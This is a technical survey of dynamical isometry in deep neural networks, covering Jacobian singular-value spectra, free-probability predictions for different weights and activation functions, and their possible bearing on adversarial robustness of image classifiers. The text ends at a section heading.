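# Dynamical isometry in deep networks: keeping gradients stable, and what that does for adversarial robustness

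## Background: gradients, Jacobians and adversarial examples

A deep neural network has dynamical isometry when a small change at one end of the network reaches the other end at roughly its original size, whatever the direction of the change. The term dates from 2013, from work on why some deep networks learn much more slowly than others. Dynamical isometry is a property of the network's input-output Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. Attackers can fool many image classifiers with changes too small for a person to see, so dynamical isometry may also affect how easy a network is to fool.

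### A network and its Jacobian

A feed-forward network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Write the input, say the pixel values of an image, as a vector $x_0$. Layer $l$ then computes

$$h_l = W_l x_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad x_l = \phi(h_l).$$

The matrix $W_l$ holds the layer's weights and the vector $b_l$ its biases. The activation function $\phi$ acts on each component separately. Two common choices are ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. In a classifier, the output after $L$ layers is a list of scores, one per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

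Now change the input to one layer by a small vector $\delta$. The weights turn this into $W_l\delta$, and the activation function multiplies each component of the result by its own slope at that point. With the slopes in a diagonal matrix $D_l$, the layer's effect on small changes is $D_l W_l$. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, write the effect of the whole network as the product

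$$J = D_L W_L \cdots D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1.$$

This is the input-output Jacobian. Its entry $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, which Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, describe as the output's susceptibility to small changes in the input. $J$ varies from one input to the next because the slopes of the activation functions depend on the input. In a ReLU network every slope is zero or one, so $J$ is a product of weight matrices with some of their rows set to zero.

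Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Backpropagation is the algorithm that works out the adjustments. It begins with $g_L$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, and multiplies by the transposed layer Jacobians, last layer first:

$$g_{l-1} = W_l^{T} D_l\, g_l.$$

The gradient for the weights of layer $l$ combines $D_l g_l$, which is propagated backward from the output, with $x_{l-1}$, which is propagated forward from the input. If $D_l g_l$ has shrunk to almost zero, the layer hardly learns. Continuing the backward pass to the input gives $J^{T} g_L$.

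### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Suppose each of 50 layers multiplies the length of the gradient by 0.9. The gradient at the first layer is then $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, times as long as at the output. With a factor of 1.1, it is about 117 times as long. Either change would seem small in a single layer, but over 50 layers no single step size suits both ends of the network. A step size that changes the last layer's weights by a reasonable amount barely changes the first layer's weights when the factor is 0.9 and changes them far too much when it is 1.1.

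Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed vanishing gradients in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence and so behave like very deep feed-forward networks. If no step's Jacobian stretches any vector by more than some $\eta$ below one, the influence of an event $k$ steps back shrinks at least as fast as $\eta^k$. The slope of the logistic sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, compared with 1 for tanh, so a sigmoid layer shrinks every gradient unless its weights stretch some direction at least fourfold. If the weights stretch nothing, fifty sigmoid layers reduce the gradient to less than $10^{-30}$ of its original size.

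Pascanu and colleagues show that gradients can explode only if every layer has large weights. Large weights do not guarantee explosion, however, because one layer may stretch a vector into a direction that the next layer squeezes. A single gain per layer cannot describe this, because a matrix generally has a different gain for each direction.

### Singular values and the definition of isometry

A matrix maps the sphere of unit vectors to an ellipsoid, and the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the matrix's singular values. Each singular value has an input direction and an output direction. The matrix maps the input direction to the output direction and scales length by the singular value. A square matrix whose singular values all equal one is called orthogonal. It preserves every length and angle, so it can only rotate or reflect. Transposing a matrix swaps its input and output directions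 but leaves its singular values unchanged, so the singular values of $J$ describe the backward pass as well as the forward one.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, defined dynamical isometry as the condition that the product of Jacobians that carries errors backward acts as a near-isometry, up to an overall scale, on a subspace of as high a dimension as possible. This means that as many of the product's singular values as possible lie in a narrow range around one constant.

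A uniform factor is acceptable because the step size can compensate for it. For example, a factor of two doubles every gradient, and a smaller step size undoes this. The restriction to a subspace is needed because a network often cannot preserve every direction. A network that maps the 784 pixels of a small image to ten scores has a Jacobian with at most ten nonzero singular values. At any given input, there are therefore at least 774 independent directions in which a tiny change has no first-order effect on the output.

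Later work usually fixes the constant at one. Pennington and colleagues require every singular value to be close to one, and point out that this also preserves the angles between error vectors. This helps learning because if two training examples call for unrelated corrections, the corrections are still unrelated when they reach the early layers.

### Why preserving length on average is weaker

Most schemes for choosing initial weights aim only to keep the mean squared singular value near one, so that a vector pointing in a random direction keeps its length on average. Applied layer by layer, this condition is called criticality in the theory of wide random networks.

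A layer with two inputs and two outputs can have singular values 1.4 and 0.2, whose squares, 1.96 and 0.04, have a mean of exactly 1. If we stack ten such layers so that the direction each one stretches most feeds into the direction the next one stretches most, the product has singular values of about 29 and 0.0000001. The network shrinks one of its two input directions almost to zero, even though the mean squared singular value of every layer is 1.

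Perfect alignment is the worst case, and it also raises the mean squared singular value of the ten-layer product from one to about 418. Random rotations between the layers would bring the expected mean square back to one, but they would not restore isometry. Rotations cannot change the product of the two singular values, which is 0.28 for each layer and about 0.000003 for ten layers, so the smaller singular value of the ten-layer product must be below 0.002 however the layers are aligned.

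Wide random matrices behave in much the same way. Saxe and colleagues multiplied 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of independent Gaussian numbers, scaled so that each matrix preserves length on average, and collected the product's singular values over 500 repetitions. As the number of factors grew, most of the singular values collapsed toward zero, while a long tail of very large ones remained. The product preserved a typical vector's length only by greatly amplifying its components along a few directions and shrinking the rest. A product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so all its singular values are one. Saxe and colleagues call preserving norms "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for isometry at large depth, and they attribute the slow training of deep Gaussian networks to their lack of isometry.

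Alignment like that in the aligned stack also arises in a simplified model of a ReLU network. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, studied products of Gaussian weight matrices with random on-off gates between them. They proved that each of the leading singular values grows or shrinks exponentially with depth at its own rate, so the ratios between them widen with every layer. Once the gaps are wide enough, the leading singular directions of successive products line up. The gates are independent of the weights, unlike those in a real network, but depth in this model pushes the Jacobian toward the bad case, in which its singular values are widely spread. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, also note that controlling the layer-wise average does not guarantee a well-behaved end-to-end Jacobian.

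### Adversarial perturbations

In the same month that dynamical isometry was defined, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described a weakness of trained networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to alter the network's decision.

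Adversarial perturbations have to be chosen deliberately, because even much larger random noise does less damage. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51 percent. Adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

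Two norms are commonly used to measure how small a perturbation is. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Moving each of 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ but 2.8 in $\ell_2$. Singular values measure stretching in $\ell_2$, while many of the best-known attacks work within an $\ell_\infty$ limit, so results in one norm must be converted before they apply to the other.

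Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why many inputs help the attacker. Take a single linear unit with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, and shift every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The unit's output moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$, though no single input has moved by more than $\epsilon$. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same trick to a whole network by treating the loss as linear near the input:

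$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}).$$

One backward pass computes the gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, this single step made a network with piecewise-linear units misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind. Whenever a step leaves the permitted neighborhood of the original input, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached similar losses nearly every time. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

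The same authors gave adversarial training its usual form. At each step, an attack looks for the perturbation that most raises the current network's loss, and the weights then move to lower the loss on the perturbed input:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and biases and $y$ for the correct label. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46 percent accuracy against their strongest attacks. The figure only describes those attacks. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out, the inner search finds an approximate maximum, so the method comes with no guarantee.

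### Bounds and certificates

A guarantee of robustness requires a limit on how fast the output can change anywhere. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For a linear layer, with distances in $\ell_2$, it equals the largest singular value of the weight matrix. ReLU and tanh each have a constant of 1. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so 50 layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of about 117, the same figure as for the exploding gradient. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that the constant can grow exponentially with depth in deep networks in general.

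The product usually far overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant, because it is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most always lined up with the direction the next layer stretches most. A large bound therefore doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, though a small one can rule it out if the margin is large enough. The margin is the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score. Together, the margin and a known Lipschitz constant give a radius within which no perturbation can change the prediction. Because a provably stable prediction can still be wrong, certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and proven stable against every perturbation up to a stated size.

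### The Jacobian in both directions

Saxe and colleagues introduced $J$ to study how errors propagate back from the output, and noted that it also "captures how input perturbations propagate to the output". Random noise spreads over all directions, so its typical effect depends on the mean squared singular value of $J$. An attacker can choose the direction with the largest singular value. In a deep Gaussian network, the mean square can be one while a few singular values are much larger, so the network can preserve the norm of random noise on average and still amplify an adversarial perturbation. Isometry removes this difference by keeping all singular values close to one.

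There are also reasons to doubt that dynamical isometry makes networks robust. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) shows that if all singular values lie within $\epsilon$ of one, the network stretches the distance between nearby inputs by at most $1+\epsilon$. This limits the effect of a small perturbation, but the condition has to hold at every point between the two inputs, and researchers usually establish dynamical isometry for typical inputs to an untrained network. Isometry also rules out small singular values along with large ones, although a classifier might resist attack by responding little to changes that don't matter to its task. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected a "fundamental tension" of this kind, because designers favor nearly linear networks for their ease of training, and the fast gradient sign method exploits that near-linearity.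 The question is whether conditioning $J$ to preserve backpropagated errors also limits how much an attacker can change the network's output.

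## Predicting the singular values from the weights and the activation function

A designer can predict the singular values of a network's Jacobian before training starts. The initial weights are random, but in a wide layer their individual differences average out, so the singular values depend on the spread of the weights, the spread of the biases, the activation function and the depth. The designer first calculates the typical size of the signals inside the network, then the mean squared singular value, and finally the whole distribution of singular values.

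Suppose every layer has $N$ neurons and the biases are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Gaussian weights are independent numbers with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. Orthogonal weights form a random orthogonal matrix multiplied by $\sigma_w$. Both kinds of weight matrix multiply the squared length of a typical vector by $\sigma_w^2$.

### The size of the signals

The input to a neuron is a sum of $N$ random terms and a bias. Across a wide layer these sums follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so a single number, the variance $q_l$, describes layer $l$. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, derived how it changes from one layer to the next:

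$$q_l = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_{l-1}}\,z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. The starting value $q_1$ is $\sigma_w^2$ times the mean squared component of the input, plus $\sigma_b^2$.

With most activation functions, $q_l$ settles at a fixed point $q^*$ that is the same for every input. In the tanh networks of Poole and colleagues, this often took only four layers, and individual simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer followed the predicted curve. Every layer then has the same distribution of neuron inputs, and therefore of slopes, so one set of slope statistics describes the whole network.

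ReLU sets the negative half of the Gaussian to zero, so the recursion becomes $q_l = \tfrac12\sigma_w^2 q_{l-1} + \sigma_b^2$. *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues, 2024) points out that with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, every value of $q$ is a fixed point, so an input keeps the variance it started with. The Jacobian doesn't depend on that variance, because the slope of a ReLU depends only on the sign of its input.

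### The mean squared singular value

The second quantity is the average effect of one layer on the squared length of a small change:

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big].$$

Here $\chi$ is the product of $\sigma_w^2$, which comes from the weights, and the average squared slope of the activation function. Over $L$ layers, the mean squared singular value of $J$ is $\chi^L$.

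Poole and colleagues derived $\chi$ by following two nearby inputs through a random network. In the ordered phase, where $\chi$ is below one, the layers draw the two inputs together until their representations nearly coincide. In the chaotic phase, where $\chi$ is above one, the inputs separate however close they were at the start. Poole and colleagues also sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks with large weights, and the deeper layers turned it into a tangled curve.

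Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that $\chi$ also determines how gradients grow or shrink in the backward pass. In a network of constant width, the mean squared gradient is multiplied by $\chi$ at each layer, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. They avoid both only at criticality, the boundary between the two phases.

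Small errors in the weight scale have large effects in deep networks. In a ReLU network half of the neurons have slope one, so $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$ and criticality requires $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. If $\sigma_w^2$ is 2.1 instead, the mean squared singular value after 100 layers is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130. If it is 1.9, the mean is about 0.006. The 2017 paper by Pennington and colleagues gives the critical ReLU network as $(\sigma_w, \sigma_b) = (2, 0)$, which should be $(\sqrt2, 0)$. *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (2018), by the same three researchers, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, has the correct pair.

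Activation functions that saturate, meaning that they level off for large inputs, have a whole curve of critical networks. The easiest way to find a point on the curve is to choose $q^*$ first and work backward. Setting $\chi = 1$ gives

$$\sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_z[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}z)^2]},$$

and the fixed-point equation then gives $\sigma_b^2 = q^* - \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_z[\phi(\sqrt{q^*}z)^2]$.

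Hard-tanh makes a convenient example. It returns its input unchanged between −1 and 1 and returns −1 or 1 beyond that, so every slope is either one or zero. The share of neurons with slope one is the probability that a Gaussian number of variance $q^*$ falls between −1 and 1:

$$p(q^*) = \mathrm{erf}\big(1/\sqrt{2q^*}\big).$$

For $q^* = 0.151$, the mean squared slope of the activation function is 0.99, so criticality requires $\sigma_w^2 = 1/0.99 = 1.0101$. The mean squared output of a neuron is 0.148, so the bias variance must be about 0.0012.

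The rule of thumb of four layers fails at this setting. By the convergence formula of Schoenholz and colleagues, each layer closes only about 7.5 percent of the remaining gap to $q^*$, so the variance needs roughly 50 layers to settle. Scaling the inputs so that $q_1$ equals $q^*$ avoids this delay, and here that requires a mean squared input component of 0.148.

### Free independence

Criticality fixes only the mean of the squared singular values. Their spread is harder to predict because it also depends on how the principal directions of successive layers line up.

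Free probability covers the case in which the directions of two large matrices have no special relation to each other, as happens when a random rotation is placed between them. The matrices are then freely independent, or free, and the spectrum of their product depends only on their separate spectra. Let $\tau(A)$ be the trace of an $N \times N$ matrix $A$ divided by $N$, which is the mean of its eigenvalues. Suppose we subtract from each of several polynomials in $A$ and in $B$ its own mean $\tau$, then multiply them in alternating order. $A$ and $B$ are free if $\tau$ of every such product tends to zero as $N$ goes to infinity.

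Two consequences follow by expanding the products:

$$\tau(AB) = \tau(A)\tau(B),$$

$$\tau(ABAB) = \tau(A^2)\tau(B)^2 + \tau(A)^2\tau(B^2) - \tau(A)^2\tau(B)^2.$$

Suppose both matrices have a mean eigenvalue of one. The second line then reduces to $\tau(A^2) + \tau(B^2) - 1$, so the variance of the product's eigenvalues is the sum of the two variances. As we multiply more free matrices, the variance grows linearly because each new factor mixes the directions that earlier factors stretched. If we instead multiplied independent random numbers with mean one, their second moments would multiply, and the variance would grow exponentially with the number of factors.

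This addition rule is enough to find the variance of the squared singular values of $J$. At criticality, the squared singular values of each layer have a mean of one, and each layer adds two terms to the variance, one from the weights and one from the slopes of the activation function.

An orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally, so it contributes zero. A square Gaussian matrix contributes one, because its squared singular values have a variance of one when rescaled to a mean of one. These rescaled values range from zero to four and follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications in Deep Learning* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reviews this law.

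For ReLU and hard-tanh, the squared slopes are one for a share $p$ of the neurons and zero for the rest. Dividing by $p$ to make the mean one gives a variance of $(1-p)/p$. Adding up the layers gives three results:

- linear network with Gaussian weights: $L$;
- ReLU or hard-tanh with Gaussian weights: $L + L(1-p)/p = L/p$;
- ReLU or hard-tanh with orthogonal weights: $L(1-p)/p$.

For other activation functions, the prediction depends on only two averages, the mean $\mu_1$ of the squared slope and the mean $\mu_2$ of the slope's fourth power. The 2018 paper by Pennington and colleagues gives the general formula for the variance of the squared singular values. At criticality with orthogonal weights, this variance is $L(\mu_2/\mu_1^2 - 1)$, and with Gaussian weights it is larger by $L$. For any activation function with a stable $q^*$, a designer can compute both averages numerically in a few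 lines of code.

### The whole distribution

The variance doesn't locate the largest singular value. For that we need the full spectrum of $JJ^T$, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $J$. The tool is the Stieltjes transform, which turns a distribution of eigenvalues $\rho$ into a function of a complex number $z$:

$$G(z) = \int \frac{\rho(t)}{z-t}\,dt.$$

The density can be recovered from $G$, since $\rho(\lambda)$ is $-1/\pi$ times the imaginary part of $G$ just above the point $\lambda$ on the real axis. The related function $M(z) = zG(z) - 1$ expands into $m_1/z + m_2/z^2 + \dots$, where $m_k$ is the mean of the $k$-th power of the eigenvalues. If $M^{-1}$ is the inverse function of $M$, the S-transform is

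$$S(y) = \frac{1+y}{y\,M^{-1}(y)}.$$

Its use is that the S-transform of a product of free matrices is the product of their S-transforms.

The matrix $JJ^T$ has each layer in it twice, once on either side, so the rule does not apply directly. But $S$ depends only on traces of powers, and a trace stays the same when we move the first factor of a product to the end. Pennington and colleagues use this to peel off one layer at a time. If all layers have settled at $q^*$, the result is

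$$S_{JJ^T} = \big(S_{WW^T}\,S_{D^2}\big)^L.$$

The ingredients are simple. For slopes of zero and one, $M_{D^2}(z) = p/(z-1)$, which gives $S_{D^2}(y) = (1+y)/(y+p)$. For orthogonal weights $S_{WW^T} = 1/\sigma_w^2$, and for Gaussian weights it is $1/(\sigma_w^2(1+y))$. Putting in the critical value $\sigma_w^2 = 1/p$ and solving for $M^{-1}$ gives

$$M^{-1}_{\text{Gaussian}}(y) = \frac{1+y}{y}\Big(1+\frac{y}{p}\Big)^{L}, \qquad M^{-1}_{\text{orthogonal}}(y) = \frac{1+y}{y}\Big(\frac{y+p}{p\,(1+y)}\Big)^{L}.$$

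These functions determine the largest eigenvalue. As $z$ decreases along the real axis from infinity to the largest eigenvalue, $M(z)$ rises from zero, and $M^{-1}$ maps each value of $M(z)$ back to $z$. The largest eigenvalue is therefore the minimum of $M^{-1}(y)$ over positive $y$.

For a linear network with Gaussian weights ($p = 1$), the minimum is at $y = 1/L$, and the largest eigenvalue is $(L+1)^{L+1}/L^L$, close to $eL$ for large $L$. Slopes of zero and one raise this to about $eL/p$. With orthogonal weights the minimum is at $y = p/(L(1-p)-1)$, and the largest eigenvalue is

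$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{L^L}{(L-1)^{L-1}} \approx \frac{1-p}{p}\,e\,\big(L-\tfrac12\big).$$

Pennington and colleagues state this last formula without restricting the depth, but the minimum exists only if $L > 1/(1-p)$. In shallower networks, $M^{-1}$ keeps falling toward $p^{-L}$, which is the largest eigenvalue.

This follows from counting dimensions. Each layer blocks a share $1-p$ of its $N$ dimensions, so a direction must satisfy at most $L(1-p)N$ conditions to avoid every blocked neuron in $L$ layers. If $L(1-p)$ is below one, the directions that satisfy all of these conditions span at least a share $1-L(1-p)$ of the dimensions. The slopes leave these directions unchanged, and each weight matrix stretches them by $\sigma_w$, so their squared gain is $\sigma_w^{2L} = p^{-L}$. No direction can have a larger gain, because no slope exceeds one. In *The Spectrum of Fisher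 Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry*, Hayase and Karakida (2021) solved for the spectrum of a related matrix exactly for two hidden layers and found the same block of directions at the top.

With 50 layers and $p = 0.99$, for instance, the largest singular value is 1.29, while the formula for deep networks would give 1.17.

The table applies these results to critical networks with 100 layers. The mean squared singular value is one in every row.

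| Activation | Weights | Variance of squared singular values | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Orthogonal | 0 | 1 |
| Linear | Gaussian | 100 | 16.5 |
| ReLU ($p = 0.5$) | Gaussian | 200 | 23.3 |
| ReLU ($p = 0.5$) | Orthogonal | 100 | 16.4 |
| Hard-tanh ($p = 0.99$, $q^* \approx 0.15$) | Gaussian | 101 | 16.6 |
| Hard-tanh ($p = 0.99$, $q^* \approx 0.15$) | Orthogonal | 1.01 | 1.65 |
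| Hard-tanh ($p = 0.999$, $q^* \approx 0.092$) | Orthogonal | 0.10 | 1.05 |

Orthogonal weights help a ReLU network very little. They reduce its largest singular value from 23.3 to 16.4, which is about the value for a linear network with Gaussian weights. In a hard-tanh network, they reduce the largest singular value tenfold. Pennington and colleagues compared the predicted spectra with those of simulated networks of width 1,000 and found excellent agreement.

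By their formulas, the largest eigenvalue of $JJ^T$ in a Gaussian network grows linearly with depth. The largest singular value is the square root of that eigenvalue, so quadrupling the depth only doubles it. They mistakenly write that the singular value itself grows linearly. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) repeats the slip in a theorem about the Jacobian's norm.

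The smallest singular values end up further from 1, proportionally, than the largest. In a wide square Gaussian matrix that preserves length on average, the geometric mean of the singular values is $e^{-1/2}$, about 0.61. Determinants multiply, so for 100 linear layers the geometric mean is $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$. In a ReLU network at least half of the singular values are exactly zero, because the last layer alone blocks half of the dimensions.

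The hard-tanh network with $p = 0.99$ is also further from isometry than one would judge from its largest singular value alone, because its singular values range from 0 to 1.65. Pennington and colleagues propose $p \approx 1 - 1/L$ as the condition for isometry up to depth $L$, which this network meets at 100 layers. But at that setting, the number of dimensions blocked in each layer, summed over all 100 layers, equals the dimension of the whole space, so no block of directions is guaranteed to pass through every layer unblocked. Making most of the singular values nearly equal requires $L(1-p)$ well below one. With $p = 0.999$, 90 percent of them equal 1.05.

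### Why ReLU cannot reach isometry and saturating functions can

With orthogonal weights, the singular values spread out only because the slope varies from neuron to neuron. ReLU has slope one for half of the neurons and zero for the other half, whatever the variance of their inputs, so the designer has no setting that reduces this variation. Rescaling the weights changes $\chi$ but not the proportion of neurons with each slope, and rescaling the data changes neither.

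The same is true of any function whose slope depends only on the sign of its input. A leaky ReLU has slope $\alpha$ instead of zero for negative inputs, and the general formula gives a variance of $L(1-\alpha^2)^2/(1+\alpha^2)^2$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100 layers, the variance is 36, which is lower than the 100 for ReLU but still far from isometry. The variance is zero only if $\alpha$ is 1 or −1, which makes the function the identity or the absolute value.

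Activation functions that set more neurons to zero are further from isometry. Price and colleagues studied functions that set most outputs to zero to save computation, including a ReLU that stays at zero until its input exceeds a threshold. If 85 percent of the neurons output zero, $p$ is at most 0.15, and the variance of the squared singular values for 100 layers is at least 567. They also found that this ReLU has no stable $q^*$ at criticality. Once random fluctuations push the pre-activation variance slightly above the fixed point, it grows exponentially with depth. Clipping large outputs restores stability, and they trained such networks successfully, but clipping does not make isometry achievable.

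Hard-tanh, tanh and the error function have a slope at or near one around zero and flatten out further away. Lowering $q^*$ along the critical curve concentrates the neurons' inputs where the function is close to linear, so the slopes become more alike. Gaussian weights remove this benefit because they add $L$ to the variance regardless of the slopes.

The drawback is that the network becomes almost linear on typical inputs. Pennington and colleagues describe the strategy as a way for hard-tanh networks to mimic orthogonal linear ones. The fast gradient sign method exploits near-linearity.

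### The same limit for different activation functions

To keep the variance of the spectrum at some value $\sigma_0^2$ as the depth $L$ grows, the designer has to lower $q^*$. Pennington and colleagues showed in 2018 that the entire distribution of singular values then converges to a limit. Activation functions that look quite different can share the same limit, because it depends only on how the slopes are distributed as $q^*$ approaches zero.

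Two families of activation functions have known limits. The Bernoulli class contains piecewise linear functions with slopes of zero and one, such as hard-tanh and a ReLU shifted to put its corner at −1/2, which makes it linear around zero. The limit for this class is $S_{JJ^T}(y) = e^{-\sigma_0^2\,y/(1+y)}$. The smooth class contains the error function and a smoothed ReLU called SiLU, and its limit is $S_{JJ^T}(y) = e^{-\sigma_0^2 y}$. The ordinary ReLU belongs to neither class and has no limit, because its slopes don't depend on $q^*$.

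The Bernoulli and smooth limits can have the same variance but different singular values, which matters for isometry. With $\sigma_0^2 = 1/4$, a Bernoulli network has three quarters of its singular values at 1.13 and the rest between 0 and 0.82, while a smooth network has all of them between 0.57 and 1.56. The piecewise function scales most directions equally but shrinks some almost to zero, whereas the smooth one distorts every direction a little.

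The two classes also need different settings. For the error function, scaled to have slope one at zero, the variance is

$$L\left(\frac{1+\pi q^*}{\sqrt{1+2\pi q^*}} - 1\right),$$

which for small $q^*$ is close to $L\pi^2 q^{*2}/2$. To hold it at one, $q^*$ has to fall from 0.052 at 100 layers to 0.0046 at 10,000. For hard-tanh a drop from 0.15 to 0.066 is enough, because the share of saturated neurons falls off much faster than the curvature of a smooth function.

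For curved activation functions, the equation for $G$ has no simple solution, so Pennington and colleagues solve it numerically. For each eigenvalue $\lambda$, they start at a point $z$ far above $\lambda$ in the complex plane, where $G$ is close to $1/z$. They lower $z$ toward the real axis in small steps, solving the equation again at each step and keeping the root nearest to the previous one. The imaginary part of the last root gives the density at $\lambda$. The method's predictions matched the singular values of simulated networks of width 1,000 at depths up to 128.

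The paper also shows that orthogonal weights are necessary. If the weight matrices have any spread in their singular values, the spread grows without bound as the network gets deeper, and no activation function with slope one at zero can compensate.

### Where the predictions stop holding

The derivation assumes that the slopes in $D_l$ are freely independent of the weights, but the weights determine the neurons' inputs and therefore the slopes. Schoenholz and colleagues made a stronger assumption, that the backward pass uses weights drawn independently of those in the forward pass.

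Mathematicians have since justified the assumption of free independence. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) derives it for Gaussian weights in almost any architecture, with activation functions that include tanh and ReLU. The record is less clear for orthogonal weights. *Almost Sure Asymptotic Freeness of Neural Network Jacobian with Orthogonal Weights* (2019) aimed to provide a rigorous foundation, but Hayase and Karakida still listed the property as an assumption two years later. Combette and colleagues (2026) treat it as rigorously established for both kinds of weights.

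Predictions that assume infinite width can be useful for networks of modest width. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks only 50 neurons wide already come close to the infinite-width prediction for the transition between order and chaos. *Free Probability for predicting the performance of feed-forward fully connected neural networks* (2021) notes that the predictions of free probability appear at relatively small matrix sizes.

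Combette and colleagues calculated how far the variance of the signals in a critical network of finite width $N$ strays from its predicted value. With Gaussian weights, the typical relative error at layer $l$ grows like $\sqrt{l/N}$, so it depends on depth relative to width. Orthogonal weights, which also make the network better conditioned, keep the error near $1/\sqrt N$ at any depth. In a network with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons, the error at the last layer is therefore about ten times larger with Gaussian weights, up to constant factors.

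The theory also assumes that $q_l$ equals $q^*$ in every layer. Combette and colleagues show that making $q^*$ zero, by removing the biases and setting $\sigma_w = 1$, fails in very deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. The signals shrink slowly from layer to layer, with $q_l$ falling as $1/(2l)$ for tanh, and the Jacobian shrinks with them. To leading order, the mean squared singular value after $L$ layers is $1/(1+2q_1L)$, which is about one sixth after 100 layers if $q_1$ is 0.025. The small biases on the critical curve prevent this shrinkage by holding $q_l$ at a positive value. But for any fixed positive $q^*$ the variance of the spectrum still grows with $L$, so the biases are not enough for a network of unlimited depth.

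Classifiers need separate treatment because their last layer reduces many neurons to a few scores. *Tensor Programs III* applies the theory only to the hidden part of the network, since a Jacobian with ten rows has no limiting distribution. Combette and colleagues find that if the number of outputs stays fixed while the width grows, the variance of the spectrum vanishes. This happens because the random last layer selects a few random directions, and each one averages over large and small singular values. The spread in the table therefore describes the hidden layers, and it has little effect on the gradients of the scores in a very wide untrained classifier.

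A limiting distribution can also miss individual singular values. It gives only the fraction of singular values in each range, which a few outliers among thousands don't affect, yet an attacker would look for exactly those outliers. Dadoun and colleagues partly address this problem for ReLU networks of fixed depth. They prove that as the network gets wider, its largest singular value approaches the same limit for a broad range of random weights as for Gaussian ones. The result also covers networks with many of their weights removed, as long as the remaining weights are rescaled.

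Their result seems to be of little use for trained weights, because it allows correlations between Gaussian weights only if the covariances are far below $N^{-5/2}$. At a width of 1,000, that is about $3\times10^{-8}$, compared with a variance of 0.002 for each weight. The condition is sufficient and perhaps not necessary, but nothing in training ensures that the weights meet it. Ge and colleagues defend using random matrices by arguing that training may add only a low-rank change to the initial weights. However, such a change can greatly alter the largest singular value while leaving most of the others close to their predicted values.

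## Choosing an initialization for a plain deep network

For a plain network, one without skip connections, the theory leads to this recipe: orthogonal weights, an activation function that is nearly linear around zero, a small $q^*$ on the critical curve, and a lower learning rate for deeper networks. ReLU and convolutional networks need changes to the recipe.

### A recipe for fully connected layers

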